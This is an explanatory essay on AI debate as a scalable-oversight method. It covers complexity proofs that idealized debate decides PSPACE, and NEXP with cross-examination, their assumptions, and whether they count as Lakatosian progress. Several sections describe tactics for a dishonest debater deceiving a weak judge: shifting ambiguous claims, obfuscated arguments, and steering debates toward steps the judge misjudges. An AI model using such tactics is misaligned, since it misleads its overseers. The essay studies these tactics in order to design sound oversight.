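# Complexity proofs about AI debate: theoretical progress and empirical content

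## The debate game, complexity classes and Lakatos's idea of progress

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who decides which one wins. The hope is that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still tell who won, and that systems trained to win such arguments will learn to give true answers. Debate is one of several methods, known as scalable oversight, that aim to make limited human supervision go further. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

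Part of the case for debate rests on mathematical proofs. Researchers have proved that an idealized debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class, and every problem in the class NEXP if the rules also allow cross-examination. Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate or see how the debate continued. The theorems assume ideal players, and people disagree about how useful they are to anyone supervising a real system. One way to make the disagreement precise is to ask whether the proofs count as scientific progress under the philosopher Imre Lakatos's unusually exact account of what progress requires.

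### The rules of the game

The game comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI. In its simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. A human judge also needs to be told what winning means, and the paper suggests an instruction to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing".

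Their running example is a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice is not allowed to switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because switching would concede that Bali beats Alaska and so amount to losing.

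That rule looks harsh, but it keeps debates short. The full reason for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies that is too big to show to anybody. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters are strong, each picks the most damaging reply at every turn, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score.

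Both debaters in this game can defend the same answer, and the intended result is that both end up doing so when the answer is right. The game doesn't require either debater to lie, but experiments often assign one the false side to test whether the honest debater, who defends the correct answer and makes only true claims, can win. The debates supply the training signal, and the trained system can then answer questions without a debate.

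The argument for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an "empirical" question. If it is true, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find these equilibria, or get close and stay there, and that the resulting debaters are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. The central claim does not guarantee any of this. For example, two debaters might learn honesty and lose the skill of spotting lies because they no longer meet any, so that the first to go back to lying would win.

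The central claim rests on the intuition that a liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything else, while the opponent chooses which part to challenge. In one informal game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel. If Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centered on the cat's green eye, Bob, who is defending "dog", has to call the eye a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob then needs another lie to cover the first. People who tried the game found lying extremely difficult when the players knew what they were doing.

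The 2018 paper also contains one formal test, which used handwritten digits rather than language. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The experimenters counted an image as a win only if the true digit beat all nine wrong ones. The liar had to name its digit in advance, and without that requirement the honest debater's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4%. These results support the central claim, but in a very forgiving setting, because a debater could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport their values.

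The claim may not hold when people judge arguments made in words. Irving and colleagues point to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may need premises that the judge rejects. Some true conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that focuses on one piece may treat those conclusions unfairly.

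### Problems sorted by difficulty

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how fast the time or memory needed to solve or check them grows. The most important dividing line is polynomial growth, where the time or memory needed for a question of size n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If a question takes n² steps, doubling its size multiplies the steps by four. Exponential growth is much faster, since 2ⁿ doubles every time n goes up by one. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

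P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Putting a list of names in alphabetical order is one.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. An example is whether 150 wedding guests can sit at ten tables so that no two people who have fallen out share a table. Finding such a plan may take a very long search, but checking one takes a few minutes.

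PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the work takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in turn-limited Go, which requires working out whether a player can force a win. The number of possible games is enormous, but a program does not have to store them all. It can play through one line of moves, record the result, and reuse the same memory for the next.

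NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of at most exponential length, checkable in exponential time. For example, suppose a country issues license plates with n digits, and a short written rule determines which pairs of plates look confusingly alike. The problem is to decide whether every possible plate can be given one of three colors so that no two confusable plates have the same color. The question fits on a page, but the natural proof of a "yes" is the complete list of colors, which has 10²⁰ entries for twenty-digit plates. A checker would then have to compare the colors of every confusable pair.

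Each class contains the ones before it. Irving and colleagues compare the lower classes to ways of training an AI system. If people can do a task themselves, such as steering a robot gripper to pick up a block, they can demonstrate it, and the situation resembles P. If they cannot do it but can recognize success, as with a robot's backflip, the situation resembles NP. Answers are harder to supervise when their flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms might also be flawed, as might any criticism of those criticisms. In the proofs, debate reaches PSPACE by letting this kind of exchange run for polynomially many turns.

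Debate came out of an attempt to better understand an earlier idea, iterated amplification. In amplification, a person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, an AI system answers those, the person combines the results, and the system trains on the combined answer. Irving and colleagues match both methods to PSPACE but use different definitions of the class, adversarial games of polynomial length for debate and recursion of polynomial depth for amplification. In practice, basic amplification relies on a person to think of good subquestions, whereas debate relies on an opponent with something to gain to look for weak spots.

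An oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can query but not inspect. The algorithm might ask "is this letter rude?", get back a yes or no, and count that as a single step. Theorists use oracles to stand for human judgment, because nobody can write a person's sense of rudeness as a program. But a proof about oracles may use only the answers, not the reasoning that produced them.

Optimal play means that each debater uses the best strategy that exists, whatever computation it takes to find it. A child can learn optimal play in tic-tac-toe, but in a debate about a hard scientific question, the best strategy may exist mathematically while no computer that anyone could build would find it. The judge in the proofs is also idealized, as a polynomial-time algorithm that is limited in what it can work out but makes no errors. Irving and colleagues list both idealizations among the things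 their theory leaves out. They describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. They draw the more modest conclusion that, in theory, the judge's weakness need not be what limits debate.

### What Lakatos meant by progress

Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who worked at the London School of Economics. He set out his idea of progress in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He was responding to Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and that scientists should drop a theory once an observation does. But good scientists often keep a theory after such an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's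 *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the standard example, in which astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, but kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it.

Lakatos's solution was to appraise research programmes instead of individual theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and a plan for development. The hard core is the set of claims that the programme's members agree not to give up when a test fails. In Newton's programme, it was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what an observer will see in the night sky, an astronomer has to add to these laws the masses and positions of the planets, the assumption that no unseen body is pulling on them, and a theory of how the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos called such additions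 the protective belt. When a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and keep the core, a rule he called the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for which idealizations to remove next and how. Newton, for example, started with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, knowing that he would have to replace this model.

Repairs alone could let scientists avoid ever admitting a mistake, so Lakatos set a condition for repairs to count as progress. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact that its predecessor did not. It is also empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A series that is both is progressive, and any other is degenerating. A novel fact has to be improbable, or even impossible, in light of what people knew before. Someone who sees one white swan, concludes that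 all swans are white and then finds a second white swan has not made progress in this sense. Einstein's theory ruled out light travelling in a straight line past a large mass, which other well-supported theories of the day allowed, and the eclipse observations supported his prediction.

Lakatos later relaxed this requirement slightly. Mercury's orbit was already known when Einstein explained it, so under the 1970 rule the explanation did not count in his theory's favour, which seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can count as novel if no rival predicted it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it.

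We can settle at once, by logic, whether a theory predicts anything new, but confirmation "may take an indefinite time". Lakatos wanted every step to add predictions but asked only that some of them come true every now and then. Taken literally, his definitions class a young programme whose predictions nobody has yet tested with a failing one. He clearly did not want that, since he also asked critics to treat young programmes leniently. Verdicts can also be reversed. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ scores to be degenerating, but thirteen years later James Flynn's work on rising scores made it the leading explanation.

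Lakatos also distinguished and numbered three complaints that people treat as one when they call a repair "ad hoc".

| Label | What is wrong with the repair | Lakatos's example |
|---|---|---|
| ad hoc₁ | It predicts no new fact | Galileo's view that earthly objects naturally move in circles |
| ad hoc₂ | It predicts new facts, but none of them is confirmed | The Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory of 1924, refuted in all its new predictions |
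| ad hoc₃ | It escapes both complaints above but is a patch that does not grow out of the programme's plan | Planck's radiation formula of 1900 |

To apply these labels to debate, suppose a liar wins by overwhelming the judge with detail, and a researcher responds with a word limit. If this implies only that the liar can no longer use that trick, the word limit is ad hoc₁. If the researcher also predicts that judges will now do better on some other kind of question, but they do not, it is ad hoc₂.

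### Where the word "theoretical" misleads

Academics usually say a field makes theoretical progress when people prove more theorems, or stronger ones. In Lakatos's sense, it makes theoretical progress when its latest theory predicts an observable fact that the previous one did not. A field can therefore prove many theorems about debate without making theoretical progress in Lakatos's sense. The theorem that optimal play can decide every PSPACE problem is true regardless of experimental results. A proof that extends this to NEXP is stronger in that it covers at least as many problems, but on its own it does not change the expected outcome of any experiment.

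A theorem about debate has observable consequences only when combined with a bridging assumption, which is a claim about real models or judges. For example, one might assume that trained debaters play nearly as well as optimal ones and that human judges rarely misjudge a short final statement. The honest debater should then usually win, including on questions the judge could not have answered alone, and experiments can test this prediction. If the honest debater keeps losing, that is evidence against the assumptions, not the theorem.

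The hard core is less obvious. The central claim is the natural candidate, but Irving and colleagues proposed testing it in each setting, whereas a hard core is protected from refutation. A looser version, that lying is harder than refuting a lie under some workable set of rules and with some suitable judge, is much better protected, because after any failed experiment there is always another set of rules to try. Lakatos allowed claims of this form at the center of a programme, and judged the programme by whether the theories built around them kept producing new facts.

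There are softer standards, and Lakatos himself used some of them. He allowed that a programme can earn credit for stimulating mathematics, as Newton's did by leading to calculus, though calculus was also a precondition of that programme's empirical success. In a 1968 essay, he also appraised a programme that was not meant to predict observations, Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that Carnap had set out to show how facts support scientific theories and had ended up with technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Such a programme degenerates when the only problems it still solves are ones it created. Lakatos did not object to a programme solving a different problem from the one it started with, if the new problem was more interesting. Debate started with the problem of how a weak judge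 can supervise a strong AI system, and one can ask whether each later theorem helps solve it.

A line of work can also stall, the condition named in the title of *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024). Lakatos divided research programmes into progressive and degenerating ones, with no separate category for stalled ones.

Nobody appears to have published an appraisal of debate in Lakatos's terms, so we have to reconstruct one from his texts and from what the researchers wrote about their theorems. The first test is whether the debate proofs, together with the assumptions people attach to them, have led to new predictions about real debaters and judges. If they have not, they may or may not pass the gentler test that Lakatos applied to Carnap.

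## What the PSPACE and NEXP proofs establish

The proofs are about a simplified debate over a yes-or-no question. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", and the true answer determines which debater is honest. They take turns writing strings of bits. The judge is an algorithm, H, that reads the question q and everything the debaters wrote, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. H must finish in polynomial time, but the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues made the debaters this strong so that the judge would be the only bottleneck.

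"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge, and a polynomial number of turns, for which optimal play gives the right answer. One debater, Alice, can force a win whenever the answer is "yes", and the other, Bob, can force one whenever it is "no".

### From one statement to PSPACE

Without debaters, the judge computes H(q) alone and can settle only problems in P. If Alice can make one statement, x, the judge can settle problems in NP, because Alice wins if some x makes the judge accept (∃x H(q, x)). In the wedding example, x is the seating plan.

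Next, let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice now needs an x that wins whatever Bob replies, so the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". For example, suppose the judge can compare any two vacation destinations. If Alice names a place that is not the best, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice can win only by naming the best. She could not have shown that a place is the best in a single statement, because that depends on all the alternatives.

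Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all".

| Number of turns | Alice can force a win if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| n, the same for every question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | ΣₙP, the nth level |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same formula, with more alternations for longer questions | PSPACE |

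One of the debaters always has a winning strategy. If Alice has no x that survives every reply, then every x has a reply that defeats it, and Bob wins by finding that reply. The same reasoning works for any number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds it into its formal definition of a debate.

The last row of the table needs an argument, because it is not obvious that a long chain of alternations is related to memory. Irving and colleagues take the argument from a textbook. It works by repeatedly cutting a computation in half.

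If a program uses S bits of memory, including those that record its current place in the code, its memory can hold at most 2^S different patterns. A program that returns to an earlier pattern will loop forever, so any run that finishes does so within 2^S steps. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes" and writes down what the memory holds at the halfway point. Bob says which half of the run contains a mistake. Alice writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after about S exchanges they are arguing about a single step. The judge runs that step to see whether Alice was right.

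If the program does end in "yes", Alice writes down the true memory contents each time, and Bob can only lead the judge to a correct step. If it does not, Alice's claim about the whole run is false. At least one half of the claim must then be false too, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. Bob picks a false half every time, so the last step is wrong. For a program with 1,000 bits of memory, the run may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. The debate takes about 1,000 exchanges, and Alice writes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

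The chain of quantifiers comes from this game: there exists a midpoint such that, for each half Bob might choose, there exists a new midpoint, and so on. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states the halving game as a theorem with explicit bounds on computation. For a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the honest debater's work grows as T log T and the judge's as S log T. The judge consults the oracle, which represents human judgment, only a fixed number of times.

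Debate in this form cannot go beyond PSPACE. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, gives the reason in a footnote. A program can work out who wins by backtracking. It plays one complete debate, gets the judge's verdict, goes back one turn, tries another statement there, and continues until it has tried everything. For each turn, it stores only the current statement and whether the player to move has found a winning option yet. This may take exponentially long, but the program only has to store one transcript and a few notes at a time. The transcript has polynomial length because the judge has to read it. So debates with a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

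None of this mathematics was new in 2018. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits the PSPACE result to papers from 1976 and 1981, and the result for a fixed number of turns to Stockmeyer and Wrathall in 1976. Those theorists used debates between all-powerful players to classify problems. Irving and colleagues added the proposal that the judge could represent a human supervisor and the players trained models, but the proof itself does not support that proposal.

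### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving game by counting primes. There are 8 primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose Alice lies and says there are 9. Barnes and colleagues work through the start of a debate with these numbers. The full debate could go as follows.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice divides her count | Bob challenges |
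|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 8 | 9 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 1–10 |
| 1–10 | 4 | 5 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 6–7, 1 in 8–10 | 8–10 |
| 8–10 | 0 | 1 | 0 in 8, 1 in 9–10 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 9, 0 in 10 | 9 |

Alice ends up claiming that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, or claimed 7 primes in one half and 2 in the other, but at least one of her two counts would still be wrong because they have to add up to her incorrect total. The judge does a few additions and tests a single number, without needing to know how many primes there are up to 20.

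The method also works on ranges too large to check number by number. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers needs about 100 halvings. Alice writes two counts at each halving, each at most 31 digits long, so the whole debate fits on two or three pages. Testing every number in the range at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. There are faster ways to count primes, and the best one that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ steps here. Bob still has to do this work to know which of Alice's two counts is false, but the judge does not.

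The same approach can determine where a simulated physical process ends up after exponentially many steps, as long as the debaters can write down its state at any moment. It works only if the process is deterministic, because a random process has no single correct midpoint state for Alice to report.

### When the state is too big to write down

Halving requires Alice to state each disputed claim in full. A program that runs for exponential time may also use exponential memory, and then Alice can only describe its state at the midpoint, not write it out. A short description will fit many different states, so a liar can change which state the description refers to as the debate goes on.

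Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in human debates about physics questions, before they had a formal version of it. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside was floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that does not make the tub overflow. An increase for the ice and air together would cause an overflow, but does not happen. The dishonest debater could therefore say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together if the opponent attacked the claim about overflow.

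One question can clear up a single ambiguity like this one, but problems arise when there are more ambiguities than the judge has time to read about. In the formal version, Alice describes the state of a huge computation at a start time, a midpoint and an end time. Exponentially many readings of the midpoint may fit some reading of the start, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even though no reading fits both. Bob knows that something is wrong, but he cannot tell which half to challenge, because each half is defensible under some reading. He cannot make Alice commit to one reading with any polynomial number of ordinary questions.

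Cross-examination deals with this by letting Bob question a copy of Alice made when she stated her claim. The copy cannot adjust its answer to suit the part of the argument under attack. In the prime debate, suppose Alice says there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 primes "between 5 and 10". Bob asks a copy whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the 2 primes are 5 and 7, but Alice has counted 5 twice, so her counts do not add up to the number of primes up to 10. If it does not, 7 is the only prime in the range. Bob chooses his challenge according to the answer. If Alice later switches to the other meaning, he shows the judge what her copy said.

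Bob questions his opponent out of the judge's sight and can quote only the exchange that matters, so even many questions take up very little of the judge's reading time. Barnes and colleagues still worried that a debater might give evasive answers, but they hoped it could not then build an argument on a point it had refused to settle.

### From forced commitments to NEXP

The license-plate problem shows how commitment extends the range of problems debate can decide. Alice claims that the twenty-digit plates have a valid coloring. The full list of colors is too long to write out or read, but anyone can ask a copy of Alice for the color of any one plate. The copy sees only that question, so its answer can depend only on the plate. The answers her copies would give for all the plates therefore make up one complete coloring, even if Alice never wrote it down.

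If a valid coloring exists, Alice's copies answer from it and Bob can't find two confusable plates with the same color. If none exists, her answers must give some pair of confusable plates the same color. Bob names that pair, which takes 40 digits. The judge asks a different copy about each plate, gets the same color both times, uses the short rule to confirm that the plates are confusable, and declares Bob the winner.

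Alice cannot avoid being caught by having her copies answer at random. If two copies often give different colors for the same plate, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. If they rarely do, their usual answers form a coloring, and Bob can point out a clash in it.

The same argument covers every problem in NEXP. By definition, a "yes" answer has a proof that some program can check in at most 2^m steps, where m grows polynomially with the length of the question. A complete record of that check forms a table, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. The first row contains the question and the proof, and the last row contains "accept". Each entry after the first row depends on only a few entries in the row above, because a simple computer changes its memory in one place at a time. The answer is "yes" exactly when a table that starts with the right question and ends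 in "accept" can be filled in without a mistake.

Alice commits to a table through the answers her copies would give. Bob names the row and column of a mistake, and the judge asks separate copies of Alice for that entry and the few entries it depends on. Bob needs about 2m bits to identify one of the table's 2²ᵐ entries. If m is 100, he can pick out one entry among 2²⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰, with 200 bits. Because Bob can point to a mistake, a polynomial-time judge can handle an exponentially long record.

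Barnes and colleagues link to a separate proof and give a sketch that adds cross-examination to the halving game. They assume that, for each bit of each state, copies of the liar made at the start of the game would give one answer more than half the time. The honest debater plays as if the liar had written all those answers down, and halves the computation until a single step is left. The liar then has to state the few bits involved in that step. If the bits match the copies' usual answers, the step is wrong. Otherwise, the honest debater questions the copies several times and very probably gets an answer that contradicts the liar.

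Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras formally prove a smaller version. In their three-move protocol, Alice writes out the full record of a T-step computation, Bob names a place where she made a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. Their definition of cross-examination lets the judge read selected parts of a transcript. This serves the same purpose here as questioning isolated copies, because either way Alice has to fix each entry before she knows whether anyone will check it.

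The protocol scales because the judge's work grows much more slowly than the length of the computation. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, where T is the number of steps. The judge's work grows as l log T, where l is the length of a question put to the oracle, and the judge needs only a fixed number of those questions. Bob can name any place in a billion-step record with 30 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let Alice supply the evidence that the program checks, as in NP. They focus on computations of polynomial length, which real systems might be able to carry out. If T is exponential, log T is still polynomial, so the judge's work remains feasible and the protocol covers NEXP. However, the debaters then need exponential time, and Alice's record is too long for anyone to write.

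The 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time* uses the same trick to measure how little a judge has to read. Its proof concerns circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down every gate's output, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, which total log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for a million gates.

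Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can still decide everything in PSPACE, and hardly anything more. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which allows the program some fixed extra information for each question length. So pointing at mistakes does not by itself take debate past PSPACE. A judge who reads k bits can reach at most 2^k different places in the record, which is only polynomially many when k is logarithmic. Reaching NEXP requires an exponentially long record and a judge who reads polynomially many bits.

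Long before anyone applied debate to AI, theorists had found another way for a judge to settle problems in NEXP. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved around 1990 that a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot talk to each other, a result known as MIP = NEXP. Both provers may lie, and they may have agreed on a story beforehand, so the judge cannot rely on either to point out a flaw. A random check of a few entries in an exponentially long record would almost certainly miss it. The proof therefore makes the provers use an algebraic encoding that spreads any flaw over much of the record, so that random checks are likely to catch it.

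With cross-examination, the opponent finds the flaw, so the proof needs no algebra, but it depends on an opponent who can find the flaw and wants to expose it. The algebra would be hard to use with a human judge, because it requires the checking rule in explicit mathematical form.

### Whether cross-examination stops at NEXP

The proofs establish that debate with cross-examination reaches at least NEXP, though people often write that it "is" NEXP, in the way that ordinary debate is PSPACE. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a catalogue of how far different supervision methods can reach under optimal play, states that every result it lists is a lower bound.

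The true limit depends on the rules. If only Alice faces cross-examination, the limit is NEXP, at least if the debaters' strategies involve no randomness. In exponential time, a nondeterministic machine can guess Alice's complete strategy, including her copies' answers to every possible question, and then try everything Bob could write.

If both debaters face cross-examination, the game can probably decide problems outside NEXP. Swapping the debaters' roles gives a game that handles coNEXP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs, and theorists generally expect coNEXP to differ from NEXP. Any problem the game decides can also be solved by a program with exponential memory, which could go through every pair of complete strategies and check whether Alice has one that beats all of Bob's.

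The exact class of solvable problems is known for related games. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* analyzes several provers who each try to maximize their own payoff. With a suitable gap between good and bad payoffs, they can settle exactly the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by querying an oracle for NEXP. This class contains both NEXP and coNEXP, but the provers follow different rules from two debaters under cross-examination.

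### What the proofs assume

The two theorems share most of their assumptions, and the NEXP theorem adds two of its own.

| Assumption | Where the proofs need it |
|---|---|
| The judge's algorithm suits the problem | Each problem can have its own H |
| The judge makes no errors | One small check decides the whole debate |
| The debaters have unlimited computing power | The honest debater has to know which half is false, or where the mistake is |
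| Both debaters play optimally | One wrong choice by the honest debater can lose the debate |
| Nobody can misreport the evidence | The judge compares the final claim with the real question or data |
| Copies are isolated (NEXP only) | Their answers must form a single record |
| Each debater knows how the other's copies would answer (NEXP only) | The honest debater has to find the flaw in a record that nobody has written down |

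The assumption about evidence is easy to overlook. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the coin. The judge in the prime debate can check for itself whether 9 is prime, but it could not check a claim about a private measurement.

A person also differs from H as a judge. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes a human who can reliably solve any problem in P. A commenter objected that people cannot multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P, but can solve very small cases of problems thought to lie outside P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, whereas a person has roughly fixed time and attention.

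Even rare errors by the judge could do a lot of damage, because Alice chooses where to put the false step. If she knows one kind of step that the judge gets wrong, she can try to steer every debate towards it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend their results to an oracle whose answers vary at random, but they leave open whether debate works with an oracle that is consistently wrong about some questions.

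Optimal play is also demanding. In a debate with 100 halvings, suppose Alice always puts her whole error in one half and Bob picks the half containing it 99% of the time. His chance of choosing correctly all 100 times is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If he picks correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%. Bob may fall far short of both figures if finding the false half takes more computation than he has, and a liar can exploit this with obfuscated arguments.

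*How to Avoid Debate* adds that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. The theorems show that the debater with the right answer has a strategy that beats every opponent, rather than simply assuming that one debater is truthful. The reward for winning is supposed to motivate that debater to use the strategy, but if neither debater uses it, the theorems guarantee nothing about the verdict. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. They point out that the judge's behavior when both debaters lie does not change optimal play, but they were unsure what effect the instruction would have during training.

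### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the cross-examination game "has no equilibria". In ordinary debate, as in chess, both players see every move. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, cite the older result that games of perfect information with a polynomial number of moves correspond to PSPACE. One side can always force a win in ordinary debate, so an equilibrium exists. Cross-examination deliberately hides information from the copies, and a zero-sum game in which a player forgets its own earlier moves need not have an equilibrium.

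A liar in this game needs her copies to agree with one another without Bob being able to predict what they will say, and these goals conflict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates cannot coordinate in secret, and they lose if they choose different moves. If a team always plays rock, the opponents foresee it and play paper. If the teammates each pick a move at random, they choose different moves two times out of three and lose. Whatever a team does, either it or its opponents would do better by changing strategy.

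An honest Alice has no such conflict, because her record contains no mistakes and she loses nothing if Bob predicts it. When the true answer is "no", Alice has a flaw to hide. If her copies shared a secret random number, they could use it to place the flaw at random among exponentially many positions, and Bob might not find it in any feasible number of questions. Barnes and colleagues exclude this by assuming that each debater knows everything the other knows. Without a shared secret, a lying Alice's copies either contradict each other or give answers that Bob can predict.

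Bob therefore has a way to win against any fixed strategy that the liar adopts, as the NEXP argument requires. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would find an equilibrium and stay near it, but if none exists, the liar and her opponent may keep changing strategies indefinitely. Barnes and colleagues expected that this might make training behave strangely or become unstable, though they did not prove that equilibria are missing. The three-move protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by having Bob read Alice's record before he replies, but this works only when the record is short enough to write out.

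### Whether the larger classes are really larger

Calling PSPACE more powerful than NP, or NEXP more powerful than PSPACE, assumes that these classes differ. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, NEXP contains the one before it, but as of late 2026 nobody has proved that any of them is larger than the one before it. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that each one is.

A proof that P and NP differ does not seem close. One way to prove it would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than every polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) report that the best lower bound for an explicit problem in NP is only about 5n gates for questions of n bits. They show that lower bounds for debate are hard to prove for the same reason, because proving that some problem in NP requires a judge to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits of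 at least 8n gates, which would already be a breakthrough.

Theorists have proved that NP differs from NEXP, so cross-examination lets an ideal judge settle some problems that it could not settle by checking a single statement from Alice. Ordinary debate has no such guarantee, because no one has proved that P differs from PSPACE. If the two were equal, the theorem of Irving and colleagues would still be true, but a polynomial-time judge could answer every question in PSPACE without any debaters.

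## The case that the proofs are progress made ahead of experiment

People who value the debate proofs can admit that proofs alone predict nothing about real AI models and still count the proofs as progress. Lakatos thought that in a good research programme, theorists often spend years on models they know to be false, and rightly pay little attention to evidence against those models. He called this the "relative autonomy of theoretical science". If debate is at that stage, its theorems are early theoretical models, and we should expect the predictions later.

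### Newton's planets and Bohr's atoms

Lakatos's best-known example, in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, is the series of models behind Newton's *Principia*. Newton started with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed sun. But by his own third law, the planet pulls on the sun as hard as the sun pulls on the planet, so the sun cannot stay still. He therefore had both bodies circle their common center of gravity. No observation prompted this change. He then added more planets, pulled by the sun but not by each other. Next he replaced the points with balls, because a point with mass would be infinitely dense. According to Lakatos, the mathematics of this step delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton went on to spinning balls, and then to planets that pull on each other. He did not worry much about the data until this stage.

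Newton could have foreseen most of these problems when he wrote down the first model, and must have known it was false. Lakatos thought this was the clearest evidence that a programme has a positive heuristic.

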